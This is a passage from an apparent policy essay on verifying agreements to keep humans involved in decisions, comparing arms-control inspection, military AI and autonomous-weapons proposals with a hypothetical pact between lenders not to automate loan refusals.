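An agreement about human involvement would usually be closer to the aircraft than to the warships, because a company can install software in a day and the software also has permitted uses. Daley illustrates the difference with an example based on Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023). A missile silo is easy to see and recognise, while a fermenter could be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A lender's software could likewise be collecting documents, which the agreement allows, or deciding which applicants to refuse.

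Coe and Vaynman's model also assumes more favourable conditions, in some respects, than the lenders face. In the model, monitoring can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm. Everyone also learns immediately when a state has finished building its new weapons, whereas a lender could finish automating and keep that secret for years.

Narrower inspections can ease the conflict between verification and secrecy. The United States first proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere, at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same access to its own. The later proposal covered one production facility, where a sensor would detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles. *AI Verification*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests a similar approach for software,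 in which inspectors would examine only enough of a system to confirm that AI cannot control certain functions, such as the use of force.

A lender could use a similar method by giving its records to an outside auditor, who would tell the rival only whether the lender had complied. Coe and Vaynman also suggest third-party monitors, but point out that both sides have to trust them. The auditor would still have to judge whether the officers' reviews were real, and the rival would have to accept that judgement without seeing the evidence.

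Daley is less confident that better technology will help. Better tools for detecting violations are also better at extracting secrets from harmless-looking data, including data the other side has stored for years. If a lender published the time of every refusal, for example, its rival could work out how fast it was growing and when its officers were on holiday. The lender might fear this and publish less, which would leave more doubt about its compliance and lead the rival to demand more access.

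How much doubt to accept is also a political choice. In early 1963, according to Daley, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and no calculation could determine how many inspections would be enough. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that required intrusive checks.

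According to Uppsala University (2026), nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight at all, a choice it calls fragile. Outside observation that caught only the largest breaches would therefore improve on many existing treaties, though it might not reassure a lender risking its business.

### Limits that an outsider can see

The lenders could follow the example of 1963 and limit their agreement to what each can observe of the others. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists this as one possible way to verify limits on military AI. States could regulate features visible from outside, such as a system's size, weight and payload, or regulate how autonomous systems behave.

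An agreement could require a minimum delay before an attack. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an article from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. It cites research which found that drivers taking back control from automated cars need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of the situation, and gain little more after seven. The rule would exempt defences against incoming projectiles, and commanders could obtain waivers.

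The article accepts that the five-second delay could put American forces at a disadvantage against an enemy that doesn't use one. It also describes a case from the Iraq war in which a Patriot battery operator had less than ten seconds before the missile hit a friendly Tornado jet. Five seconds may therefore be enough time for an operator to exercise judgement, but too little to make that likely.

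The proposal is for American law, and it would work less well as an agreement between rivals. An enemy can see the attack but not the recommendation, so it doesn't know when the five seconds began. It also can't tell an attack made under a waiver from a violation. A fixed delay after a public event is much easier to check. If the lenders promised to wait a day after each application, either could test the other by applying for a loan.

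Even a perfectly observed delay does not show that anyone used the time to think. A delay mainly helps by reducing the reward for automation, as speed bumps on stock exchanges do for fast trading. It would also slow down honest lenders and their customers.

The dispute over delays is much older in nuclear policy. NTI's *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear Use by Increasing Leadership Decision Time*, from an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, proposes taking weapons off "prompt-launch status" so that leaders have longer to decide. Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, surveys the arguments over such measures, including a defence of the existing posture that emphasises deterrence. A delay from physical work, such as fitting a warhead to a missile, is harder to remove secretly than one in software, but it could give each side a reason to race through that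 work in a crisis.

The lenders could also agree to make no more than 24,000 refusals a day, so that neither could use software to grow far beyond what its officers could handle. A lender that made 20,000 refusals a day could still dismiss all 50 of its officers and remain within the limit. Setting the cap per officer would prevent this, but each lender would then have to verify how many officers the other employed and what they did.

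Physical limits are easier to verify but usually prohibit more than the parties want. Altmann writes that a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be best for verification, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and missile mounts. He thinks it is too late for such a ban because too many countries already own armed drones.

### Recent proposals for AI agreements

People have also looked for something physical to measure when checking agreements about AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes equipment used for the INF Treaty that could tell missile types apart by the neutrons they gave off. Experts on both sides could check these measurements against objective standards. The paper finds no comparable method for detecting harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens.

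Computing power is the closest substitute, because a large training run needs chips, electricity and cooling that are hard to hide. Daley's main example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size. Companies would keep records that reveal tampering, and a joint body would compare them with lists of chips. This could verify the size of a run reasonably well, but it would reveal almost nothing about human involvement, because a data centre uses the same electricity whether a researcher or a program chose the experiment.

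*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, finds that researchers have proposed many verification methods but have been less clear about how to combine them. A good combination would use each method to cover another's weak points without creating new ones. For example, a delay removes a cheating lender's gain from speed, and a staff count removes most of its wage savings.

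*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers self-reporting alongside verification. An agreement must carefully define what each side reports, as the EU's moderation database shows. According to Trujillo and colleagues, a single field in the database could hold either the date of a post or the date a user registered an account. An observer who subtracted it from the removal date could mistake the age of an account for the time a moderator took to act.

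A rival would try to get around any such system. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) therefore makes deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions when it examines possible agreements. The lenders should do the same, because a test that works on companies with nothing to hide may fail once a company has a reason to beat it.

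### Which promises an outsider could check

An outsider can verify some promises without help if they concern only times and totals, such as "No refusal will go out within a day of the application" or "We will refuse no more than 24,000 applications a day". The German noon rule for petrol prices is of this kind. The observer needs only a complete record or a way to take unannounced samples.

A promise that a person will review every refusal for at least one minute is harder to monitor. The observer can establish a breach if there are clearly more refusals than all the available people could review. Below that level, a fast reply or a sudden change in the pattern of refusals justifies a request for records, but not an accusation. The same is true of a promise that a person will select every target.

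The agreement should also state what happens if records are missing. Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that autonomous weapons with little or no data link may leave few operator logs or video feeds after an attack. Counting missing records in the owner's favour would make the weapons that most need checking the easiest to excuse, but always treating them as proof of a violation could condemn an honest army whose equipment the enemy had destroyed. A reasonable compromise would be to require each army to keep a copy away from the battlefield and to treat repeated gaps as a breach.

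Outside observers cannot verify other promises, such as that a reviewer will pay attention or that people will make the few decisions that matter most. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) reports that the chair of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in an April 2026 report. Observers could not verify a promise that broad either, because two states could accept the wording and still disagree about whether each attack complied with it.

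The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch is hard to monitor because it is vague and launch decisions are too rare to sample. European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* points out that the statement by Biden and Xi did not define how human control should work in practice. It argues that leaders must at least know which assessments came from AI, be able to challenge them, and have the time and authority to disregard them. A rival could not observe any of these conditions from outside.
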